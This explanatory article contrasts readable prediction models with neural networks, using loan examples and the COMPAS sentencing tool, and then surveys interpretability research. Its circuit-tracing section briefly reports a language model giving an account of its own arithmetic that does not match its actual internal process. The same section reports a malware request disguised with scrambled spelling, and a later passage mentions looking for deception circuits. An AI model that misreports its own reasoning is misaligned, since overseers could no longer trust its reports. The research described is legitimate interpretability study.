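# Interpretable models, deep learning, and whether the law should require explainability

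## What makes one model readable and another a black box?

A prediction model is a rule for using known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient will have a seizure, or whether the police will arrest a released prisoner again. In machine learning, a computer program derives the rule from past cases with known outcomes. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to read and check. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is either too complicated for a human to comprehend or proprietary, meaning that its owner keeps it secret.

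Many people who build models believe that making a model readable makes it less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data whose columns have a plain meaning. Who is right partly determines whether the law should require that systems used for important decisions be built so that people can understand them.

### One loan application, four models

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. For each applicant, it knows the number of late payments in the past two years, debt as a share of yearly income, and years in the current job. One applicant, Dana, has three late payments, debts equal to 45% of her income, and one year in her job. These inputs are realistic. Zachary Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses debt ratio and late payments, among other things, and gives interpretability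 as a reason for its choice of model.

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to an end point, a "leaf", that holds the prediction. The bank's tree has three questions:

1. Two or more late payments in the past two years? If no, lend.
2. Debt above 40% of yearly income? If no, lend.
3. Less than two years in the current job? If no, lend. If yes, refuse.

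Dana answers yes three times and reaches a leaf where 36% of past borrowers defaulted. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%, so it refuses her. She can see why, and what would have changed the decision, such as another year in the job. The program that built the tree chose the questions and cut-offs by trying many on the bank's old loans and keeping those that best separated the people who defaulted from those who paid.

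A points score decides by addition. Suppose the bank gives one point for each late payment (up to four), two points for debt above 40% of income and one point for less than two years in the job, and refuses anyone with five or more. Dana has six. Points for one factor can make up for a lack of points for another, which this tree doesn't allow. An applicant with four late payments and six months in the job reaches five points however small the debt, while the tree would have approved the same person at the second question. Hospitals use scores of this kind. In lecture slides under the same title as the paper, Rudin describes 2HELPS2B, which doctors use to judge the seizure risk of critically ill patients from six signs, five worth one point each and the sixth worth two. A total of zero means a risk below 5%, three means 50%, and six or more means 95.3%. A learning algorithm produced the score,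 though it looks like something a committee of doctors drew up.

An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input. The bank reads off the height of each curve at Dana's values, adds the heights to a starting value, and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Let the starting value be −3.0, and let the curves give 1.2 for her late payments, 0.9 for her debt and 0.4 for her short time in the job. The sum is −0.5, which makes her risk 38%, and the bank refuses her again. But suppose the debt curve is flat up to 25% of income and climbs steadily after that. Then nothing special happens at 40%. Cutting her debt to 39% would get Dana the loan under the tree and under the points score; under the additive model it would only bring her risk down to 32%, and she would have to get her debt down to about 25% of income. So three readable models can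 agree on the refusal and still give her different advice. (Some additive models also include a few curves for pairs of inputs, which a person can still plot and inspect.)

A neural network would take the same three numbers and pass them through layers of small units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, a number specific to that unit and input, then adds up the products and a constant. The unit then applies a nonlinear step, which in one common version changes a negative total to zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. A unit might have a weight of 0.8 on late payments, 2 on debt share and −0.5 on years in the job, and a constant of −1.5. Dana's total is then 2.4 + 0.9 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.3, which the unit passes to the next layer. For someone with the same debts and late payments but ten years in the job, the total is −3.2, so the unit's output is zero, and it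 would still be zero with one late payment more or fewer.

The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on until a final unit gives the risk. The nonlinear steps make the effect of a late payment depend on Dana's other two facts, in a different way at each unit. Without those steps, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, almost as easy to read as the points score. Even a modest network, with two layers of 100 units between input and output, has 10,601 weights and constants, and no single one is the weight for late payments. "Deep" learning uses networks with many layers.

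### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton complained that researchers used the word interpretable for several different properties, often without saying which, and separated three of them.

In the strictest sense, a model is readable if a person can work through every calculation from inputs to prediction by hand in a reasonable time. Dana's tree and her points score easily meet this standard. In a weaker sense, a model is readable if a person can understand each part: every input, question and curve. The additive model meets this standard, even if few people would want to work out the exponential on paper. A still weaker sense requires understanding only the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a plain weighted sum will settle on one best solution. Lipton noted that nobody could guarantee this for deep networks, so they failed even the third test.

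Later writers have stretched the third sense a little. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure by which a model reaches its output, and gives the example of nearest neighbours, which finds the past case most similar to the new one and predicts the same outcome. That procedure is easy to understand, but on its own it doesn't show which of Dana's three facts counted against her. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods, still uses the threefold division, placing decision trees under the first sense, additive models under the second and nearest neighbours under the third.

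A model's readability depends on its size as well as its type. If the bank let its tree grow to 5,000 leaves, the tree would contain 4,999 questions. If it grew evenly, each applicant would still pass through only twelve or thirteen of them, so a clerk could trace Dana's refusal in a couple of minutes. But the clerk couldn't take in the whole model. To find out whether the tree ever counts a longer time in the job against somebody, the clerk would have to search thousands of branches. The big tree therefore fails the first sense but passes the second, since each question is still in plain English. Lipton distinguished the size of a model from the work of a single prediction, and concluded that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Billa and colleagues accordingly use the size of a tree as a rough stand-in for its readability.

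The second sense has its own weakness, because a readable part can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may link vaccination to higher or lower risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight on vaccination is easy to read in both versions, but a reader who takes it for the vaccine's effect will be wrong in at least one of them.

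Rudin doubts that a single definition of interpretability could fit every field and describes a spectrum instead. People usually call a model interpretable if it meets the first or second sense, so that a person can follow how the model itself works. Understanding only how it was trained is not enough.

### Secrecy and complexity

A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complex to understand. If the bank kept its three-question tree secret, Dana couldn't see how it worked, even though the tree is simple enough for a child to use. Publishing all 10,601 numbers in the bank's neural network would remove the secrecy, but she still wouldn't understand how the network worked.

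The best-known case of secrecy is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that American courts and prison services use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, first developed it in 1998. Its scores run from 1 to 10, and a 4 places a person in the fourth-lowest tenth, by risk, of a comparison group of other offenders. Northpointe's own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) prints the formula for the risk of violent crime. It is a weighted sum of five items: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the terms of supervision, and problems with work and education. The guide prints only the letter *w* in place of the weights. On paper, COMPAS is closer to Dana's points score than to a neural network, but an outsider can't calculate a score without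 the weights.

Some critics also call COMPAS complicated, a much weaker charge than secrecy. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe it as resting on 137 variables from a questionnaire. The company, equivant, rejects that figure in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a journal article that had used the same number. It objects that most of the 137 answers concern an offender's needs and play no part in the risk score. The 2012 guide supports the company, listing 28 items behind the violence score and 25 behind the general one. A spreadsheet could handle that many items, though a judge could not combine them mentally.

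Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge cited his high COMPAS scores among the reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of the scores because Northpointe treated their calculation as a trade secret. His case reached the Supreme Court of Wisconsin as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the report, such as the entry for twelve earlier arrests. He still had no way to check how the formula used those answers. The court upheld the sentence but ordered that future reports warn judges about the secrecy.

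Rudin and colleagues tested whether age enters the general score as a plain weighted term, as the documentation indicates. If it did, they reasoned, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, would fall along a straight line. In data from Broward County, Florida, the lowest scores instead drop by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, and by only 0.021 per year after 50. Only the company can say whether the documentation is misleading or the team, which could not see all of the inputs, made a false assumption.

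### A readable model and an explanation added later

Suppose the bank uses the neural network and Dana asks why it turned her down. The bank could run a second program that examines how the network's output changes across cases similar to hers and reports, "mainly your late payments". This is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. It may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the network computed. The tree avoids this problem because its three questions are the calculation itself.

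Rudin objects that an explanation added later can't match the network everywhere, since one that agreed with it in every case and every step would be a readable replacement for it. An approximation can also predict the right output from the wrong inputs. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 Broward County defendants with what those people did over the next two years. They also fitted their own model to the scores, and concluded that being black raised a defendant's score even after allowing for criminal history. Rudin and colleagues answer that ProPublica's model assumed a straight-line effect of age, and that if the true effect is curved, the apparent effect of race may come from the mismatch. They may be right, though their own reconstruction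 is also a guess about a formula they have never seen. Lipton gives the case for adding an explanation later, which is that it leaves the original model unchanged, so the bank gives up no accuracy.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

To find out which model predicts better, the bank has to test both on cases that neither was built from. Suppose it has records of 10,000 old loans. It builds the models from 8,000 of them, the training data, and keeps the other 2,000 as test data. Scores on the training data wouldn't show which model predicts better, because a tree with a separate leaf for every past borrower would get all 8,000 cases right just by storing the answers.

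Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. It is simple to understand but easy to misuse. If 200 of the 2,000 test borrowers defaulted, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 90% accurate but identifies none of the defaulters.

For that reason researchers often report the AUC, or area under the curve, where the curve plots the share of defaulters caught against the share of repayers wrongly refused as the cut-off for refusal moves. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. In a test on five borrowers, the model might give risks of 70% and 30% to the two who defaulted, and 40%, 15% and 10% to the three who repaid. That makes six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter has the higher score in every pair except 30% against 40%, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random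 scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Accuracy, by contrast, depends on the cut-off. The model is right about four of the five borrowers if the bank refuses those with risks above 20%, but only three if it refuses those above 35%.

The 2012 guide reports AUCs for COMPAS of between 0.65 and 0.74 across studies in Michigan, New York and California, and rates anything from 0.70 to 0.75 as "moderate to strong". At 0.70, the score ranks the wrong person higher in three out of ten pairs. The guide compares these figures with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69 for a rival tool, the LSI-R, and concludes that COMPAS generally does as well or better. But the LSI-R figures come from different studies of different offenders, and the guide acknowledges that AUCs vary with the population and the outcome measured. A gap of a few hundredths between two models means little unless both were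 tested on the same cases.

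## Why can specialists not say how a deep network reaches a decision?

An engineer at the bank could print all 10,601 numbers in its neural network, redo Dana's calculation by hand, and get the same risk figure as the computer, but still couldn't tell Dana what about her mattered. An explanation needs intermediate steps that mean something to a person, and several features of deep networks combine to prevent their steps from having such meaning.

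### Nobody chose the intermediate steps

Every question in the tree is about a column that the bank chose to include in its data, such as "late payments". The outputs of the network's first layer are 100 new variables that nobody at the bank chose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to look inside networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Programmers choose the number of layers and the measure of error. The training program starts with random weights. It then runs old loans through the network, measures how wrong the predictions are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times.

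No word exists for what the unit that gave Dana a total of 1.3 measures. An engineer might label it "unreliable newcomer", since late payments and debt raise the total and years in the job lower it. But an applicant who has never paid late, started work today and owes 140% of a year's income also gets exactly 1.3. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, acknowledges the same problem on a far larger scale. In its blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, it writes that its models' strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

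### Three features in two units

A network's decisions would be easier to explain if each unit stood for one thing. Some units in image-recognition networks do, responding to curves and little else. In language models such units seem to be rare, and most respond to several unrelated things. A single concept also usually corresponds to a pattern across many units. Researchers call this distributed representation, and Barez and colleagues trace it to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986.

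Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer a reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They suppose that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction in the space of unit values. A network with more features than units can still represent them all by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

The smallest example needs two units and three features, say "legal text", "Korean text" and "DNA sequence". Give each a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

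- legal text: (1, 0)
- Korean text: (−0.5, 0.87)
- DNA sequence: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a feature by setting its two units to these values. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying the units' values by that feature's pair of numbers and adding the results. If only "legal text" is present, the units hold (1, 0). The reading for legal text is 1, but the readings for the other two are −0.5 each, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. These unwanted readings are called interference, which a purely linear network could not remove. A nonlinear unit removes it by turning negative values into zero.

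| Features present | Values in the two units | Readings (legal, Korean, DNA) | After the nonlinear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Legal and Korean | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, each reading falls to half its true value, and when all three are present, the units look the same as when none are. So the trick is useful only if features are rare. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.7% of cases, compared with 50% if each is present half the time.

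Elhage and colleagues found this dependence when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But the example shows why a network's weights are hard to read. The first unit responds to all three features, and "Korean text" can't be found in either unit alone.

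### Combinations, size and chance

An engineer who knew what every unit stood for would still have to deal with the nonlinear steps. With three inputs, each first-layer unit has a flat plane that separates the possible applicants for whom it is on from those for whom it is zero. A hundred such planes can divide the space of applicants into as many as 166,751 regions. Within each region the first layer is a fixed set of weighted sums, and at least one of those sums changes when an applicant moves into another region. The second layer divides the regions further. The engineer could work out the exact formula for Dana's region and tell her what slightly less debt would do, but the answer might no longer be true if her number of late payments changed by one.

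Size is another problem. At ten seconds a number, reading the bank's network would take about 29 hours. At one second a number, reading a language model with nine billion weights would take 285 years, and the leading models are much bigger. Reading them all would not necessarily help, because in a network with superposition, some weights connect features that are never active together. These weights have no effect in practice, however large they are. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard them as a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole instead of one example at a time.

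Finally, since training starts from random weights, a second run on the same 8,000 loans produces a different network. Turning the three directions in the example above by 30 degrees leaves the angles between them unchanged, so every reading stays the same and the network predicts exactly as before. But the first unit, which responded to all three features, no longer responds to DNA. Anyone who had worked out what each unit did in the first network would have to start again. Two equally accurate networks can also rely on different features. If people new to their jobs also tend to pay late, one network may rely mainly on job tenure and the other on late payments. The two would then give different predictions for a new employee who always pays on time.

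### Unpacking the features

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's steps from the inside. If features lie packed together at odd angles, a second program might be able to unpack them, and the usual one is a sparse autoencoder. Researchers run a large amount of text through a language model and record the values of one layer's units as a list of numbers, *h*. An encoder turns *h* into a much longer list, *z*. A decoder then tries to rebuild *h* as *b* + *Dz*, where each column of *D* is the direction of one feature and *b* is a constant. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

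‖*h* − *b* − *Dz*‖² + λΩ(*z*)

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the list. The second, Ω, penalizes activity in *z* so that only a few entries are active at once, and λ sets the penalty's weight. An ideal autoencoder trained on the two-unit example would find the three directions and recover "legal text, and nothing else" from (1, 0). Researchers then read the passages that activate each entry most strongly, label the entry, and check whether the label predicts its activity in new passages.

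That formula does not require the features to be ones that the network itself uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and stress the difference between a feature that a person can interpret and one that is faithful to the computation. They describe a test on artificial data with 128 known features, where one common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50. With real language models, nobody knows the right setting because nobody knows the true features. In several other tests, features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained networks.

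Changing a feature and watching the output gives better evidence, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where an intervention changed a model's answer by sending the signal along a path the model did not otherwise use.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic and applied it to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has layers of ordinary units like the bank's, and between them attention layers, which move information from one token to another. The method goes as follows:

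1. Train a substitute for the ordinary layers. It reproduces their outputs using up to 30 million features, of which a few hundred are active for any one token.
2. Choose a prompt. Wherever the substitute gets a value wrong, add an error term to correct it. Copy the attention patterns from the original model.
3. For each pair of active features, multiply the activity of the earlier one by the weight that connects it to the later one. The result is a graph of what contributed to what, sometimes with millions of links.
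4. Cut the graph down to about a tenth of its nodes, which gives up roughly 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Go back to the original model, suppress a group of features and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Given "36+59=", the model answers 95, and the graph shows two main calculations side by side. One handles only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates "the sum ends in 5", like an entry in a memorised addition table. The other estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 makes a sum near 92. Neither is enough by itself, but together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92.

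When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but it produced 91, so the graph is only roughly right.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, then asked the model how it had got its answer. Its reply described the method children learn at school, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The explanation was correct arithmetic but not faithful to the process shown in the graph. The researchers traced this exchange too and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

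The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that did not look like addition. In one academic reference, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal was published. Counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Addition is unusually easy to check because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and Ameisen and colleagues could chart each feature on all of them. They still made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from text examples alone, at one point mistaking the 6-and-9 feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature. Researchers could not chart a feature for financial distress, for example, on every possible input.

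Lindsey and colleagues also tried medical questions, which are closer to the decisions that concern lawmakers. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The graph linked the prompt to this answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. In another case, about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, they couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was weighing two heart conditions against each other.

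### How much the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues measured some of the gaps. Without the corrections of step 2, their best substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from Goodfire, a company that specialises in this field, reports 59% token accuracy for its own version. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the substitute reproduced the layers' outputs with an error of 21.7%. In one example graph from the smaller model, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced to the words of the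 prompt, while the other 39% came from error terms, which nobody can interpret. When Ameisen's team disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The model refused the request, and the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal.

The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the graph can leave out how the model found an answer. When asked in a multiple-choice question for the year in which the Second World War ended, the model chose option B. The graph showed that the model had marked B as correct but not how it had done so, because that step was in the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to cover attention.

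### Where the field stood in late 2026

Graphs of this kind still need an expert to read them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes unit values in ordinary English instead. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of unit values into a paragraph of text, and the other rebuilds the values from that paragraph alone. The rebuilt values account for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

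The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. But the descriptions also contain invented details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. And a description of what a layer contains does not explain how the network uses it, an objection stated in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

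Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests a limit to any method that relies on words. It describes a small set of internal representations that a model can report and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing.

The most optimistic reading comes from Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher formerly at OpenAI, who argued in an October 2026 blog post that networks have a fairly orderly structure that researchers had been misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the post revisits a well-known puzzle, a unit in an old image-recognition network that responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata contends that the unit responds to a V shape they share. If many puzzling units are like this one, some that seem to represent several concepts represent a single concept that people hadn't thought of. The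 headline claim of DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, is that 90% of neurons have an explainable function. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The two percentages are less contradictory than they look, because researchers can know what a unit responds to without knowing how billions of weights turn those responses into an answer. The field also has no agreed measure of how well somebody understands a network on which to base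 either figure.

Some specialists have lowered their aims. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards practical safety problems where it could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Others prefer to train networks to be readable from the start, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

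Barez and colleagues expect studying a network's internals to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can catch faults that tests of behaviour miss. They are much less confident that anyone will fully explain a network. Training the substitute features for a nine-billion-weight model can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and they consider the same job intractable for the largest models. Small networks have also proved harder to explain than expected. One team explained how networks trained on a problem in abstract algebra solved it, a second found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to say how much of a network they have examined. A team that has examined only the highest-scoring tenth of a model's components should report that it found no circuit for deception there,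 not that the model has none.

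## Why do interpretable models often predict less well?

The bank could avoid these difficulties by keeping its three-question tree. But the tree is readable only because it has few questions and each one concerns a single column. If a tree with these restrictions can't represent the pattern in the data, it will make mistakes that a neural network can avoid. The number of these mistakes depends on the restriction.

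### One column at a time

At each question, an ordinary decision tree compares a single column with a cut-off. On a graph with one column along each axis, every cut runs parallel to an axis. Suppose that borrowers repay whenever their monthly income, *x*₁, is greater than their monthly spending, *x*₂, and that applicants are spread evenly over a square with both amounts on a common scale from 0 to 1. The true border between good and bad loans is the square's diagonal, but a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of horizontal and vertical cuts.

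The tree builds the staircase by cutting the square into *n* upright strips of equal width, then cutting each strip once across, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. This gives it 2*n* leaves. In each strip, the tree misclassifies two small triangles between the diagonal and the step. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2*n*) and an area of 1/(8*n*²), so the tree misclassifies 1/(4*n*) of the square in total, which is 2.5% with 20 leaves and 0.25% with 200.

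No other arrangement of 2*n* leaves does better. A leaf that contains a piece of the diagonal also contains the whole square with that piece as its diagonal, and because the leaf predicts only one class, it gets half of that square wrong. The total error is smallest when each leaf contains an equal length of the diagonal, as it does here.

The rule "income minus spending is above zero" is a single slanted line, and it makes no errors. An additive model can represent it, because the line is a sum with one term per input. A tree can use it too if somebody adds a column for the difference. The bank did something similar for Dana, since "debt as a share of income" combines two amounts, and a cut at 40% is a slanted line on a graph of debt against income. But somebody had to know that the ratio mattered, whereas a network can learn a useful weighted sum during training, because every unit in its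 first layer computes one.

### Facts that matter only in combination

Additive models have the opposite weakness. Suppose an online shop knows whether the card used for each payment is foreign and whether the delivery address is foreign. If neither is foreign, the customer is local, and if both are, a foreign customer is ordering something to be sent home. Suppose also that a payment is fraudulent when exactly one of them is foreign. Computer scientists call this rule "exclusive or", or XOR.

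An additive model gives each payment the score *c* + *f*(card) + *g*(address) and flags it if the score is above zero. To get all four cases right, it must score both mixed cases above zero and both matching cases at zero or below. But the two mixed scores add up to 2*c* + *f*(yes) + *f*(no) + *g*(yes) + *g*(no), and so do the two matching scores. This total can't be both above zero and at or below zero, so the model gets at least one case wrong, whatever *f* and *g* are. It can get three right by flagging any payment with a foreign card or a foreign address, but this wrongly flags the foreign customer, who has both. A tree gets all four right by splitting first on the card and then, on each branch, on the address.

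Ordinary training might not get even three of the four cases right. If the cases are equally common, neither fact on its own changes the risk, so a model trained to give accurate probabilities learns two flat curves and predicts a 50% risk for everybody.

Adding a small table for the pair fixes this, as long as only a few pairs matter. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, and nobody could understand a model that used them all.

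### Rules too long for a small tree

The payment rule can be extended to *k* yes/no inputs, where the answer is yes if an odd number of them are true. Changing any one input changes the answer, so if a path through the tree skips an input, its leaf contains cases with both answers. A tree that makes no mistakes therefore has to test all *k* inputs on every path, which takes 2^*k* leaves, one for each combination. Ten inputs require 1,024 leaves, and thirteen require 8,192, which is more than the 8,000 loans the bank has to learn from.

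A network can express the same rule with one layer of *k* units. Each unit counts the true inputs, subtracts its own constant (0, 1, 2 and so on) and replaces a negative result with zero. The output adds the first unit's value, subtracts twice the second's, adds twice the third's, and keeps alternating. With three true inputs this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and with four it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. For ten inputs, the network needs 121 weights and constants instead of 1,024 leaves, though training may not find values that work.

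Few real outcomes depend on whether a count is odd, but a more ordinary rule, "raise the alarm if at least five of these ten signs are present", also takes a large tree. The tree can stop only after finding five signs present or six absent, and there are 462 ways for that to happen, each with its own leaf. A rule that is too long in one readable form may be short in another. A nurse could apply this one as a points score by counting the signs present.

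People who want readable trees therefore have to limit their size. In their comparison of interpretable methods, Billa and colleagues allowed at most six levels of questions, or 64 leaves. Such limits can make trees much less accurate. Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, trained trees on a dataset called Avila to identify which of twelve copyists wrote part of a medieval Bible. Their best tree with four levels classified 60.8% of new cases correctly. With eight levels, and up to 256 leaves, the figure was 91.5%.

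### Good trees that the program never finds

A training program may fail to find a small, accurate tree even when one exists. The standard program, CART ("classification and regression trees"), dates from 1984 and works greedily. It tries every possible first cut, keeps the one with the best immediate result, and does the same within each branch, without going back to change earlier cuts.

CART commonly compares cuts using the Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases in a group with the outcome of interest. The impurity is 0.5 for an even mix and zero when every case in the group has the same outcome. Half of the shop's payments are fraudulent, so the impurity starts at 0.5. Splitting them by card or by address leaves two groups that are each half fraudulent, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Because no first cut reduces it, CART may stop without splitting, leaving a single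 leaf that is right half the time. Zou and colleagues use the same four cases to show that a program searching two levels ahead finds the perfect tree.

An unnecessary column can add to the problem. Suppose the shop also records whether the order came at night, and this matches fraud 55% of the time, whatever the card and address. Splitting on it lowers the impurity to 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, so CART uses it for the first split. If the tree may have only two levels, one is now left, and neither the card nor the address helps on its own. The finished tree is 55% accurate, although a two-level tree using the card and address would be perfect. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen at any depth. For some data, greedy trees stay close to 50% accuracy, while the paper's method comes close to 100%.

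On real data, the gap between greedy trees and the best possible trees is usually smaller. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the best possible trees beat greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) reports an average advantage of 5% over CART at the same size limit. Zou and colleagues' figures show an average gain of 3.7 points for eight-level trees on eight larger datasets, but more than half of that gain comes from Avila, where CART's accuracy was only 74.9%. On several of the others, the gain was less than one point.

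### How to search without trying every tree

Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Programs can still solve many practical cases by proving that large families of trees aren't worth trying. The best-known is GOSDT, pronounced "ghost", which Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. It looks for the tree with the lowest value of

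share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is a penalty that the user chooses. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding.

Suppose the best tree found so far for the bank misclassifies 6% of the loans and has four leaves, so its penalty is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The program is now checking a half-built tree with two finished leaves, whose mistakes already amount to 8% of all loans. The unfinished part needs at least one more leaf, so even if that part makes no mistakes, the penalty will be at least 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. The program can therefore discard the half-built tree and every tree that could grow from it, possibly millions, without checking them.

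GOSDT keeps two such limits for every group of borrowers it considers. The upper limit is the group's score if it becomes a leaf at once, where a lower score is better. The lower limit includes mistakes that no tree can avoid, which arise when borrowers with identical answers had different outcomes. The program also stores its results so that it solves each group only once, since asking about late payments and then debt leads to the same groups as asking in the reverse order. The limits move closer together as the program explores, and when they meet for the whole dataset, it has proved that no tree has a lower score. If someone stops it early, it can report how far from the best its tree might be.

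Numerical columns make the search much harder, because every distinct debt level in the data adds another possible cut-off. Skipping cut-offs between neighbouring cases with the same outcome shortens the search but can reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues built a small dataset where doing so lowers the best achievable accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

Brita and colleagues use a safe shortcut. If moving a cut-off sends 12 borrowers to the other side, the lowest possible number of mistakes changes by at most 12. Suppose the best tree so far makes 480 mistakes, and the best tree of the same depth that starts by splitting borrowers at 40% debt makes 520. Then no cut-off within 40 borrowers of that one can produce fewer than 480 mistakes, so the program skips them all.

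### What the search costs

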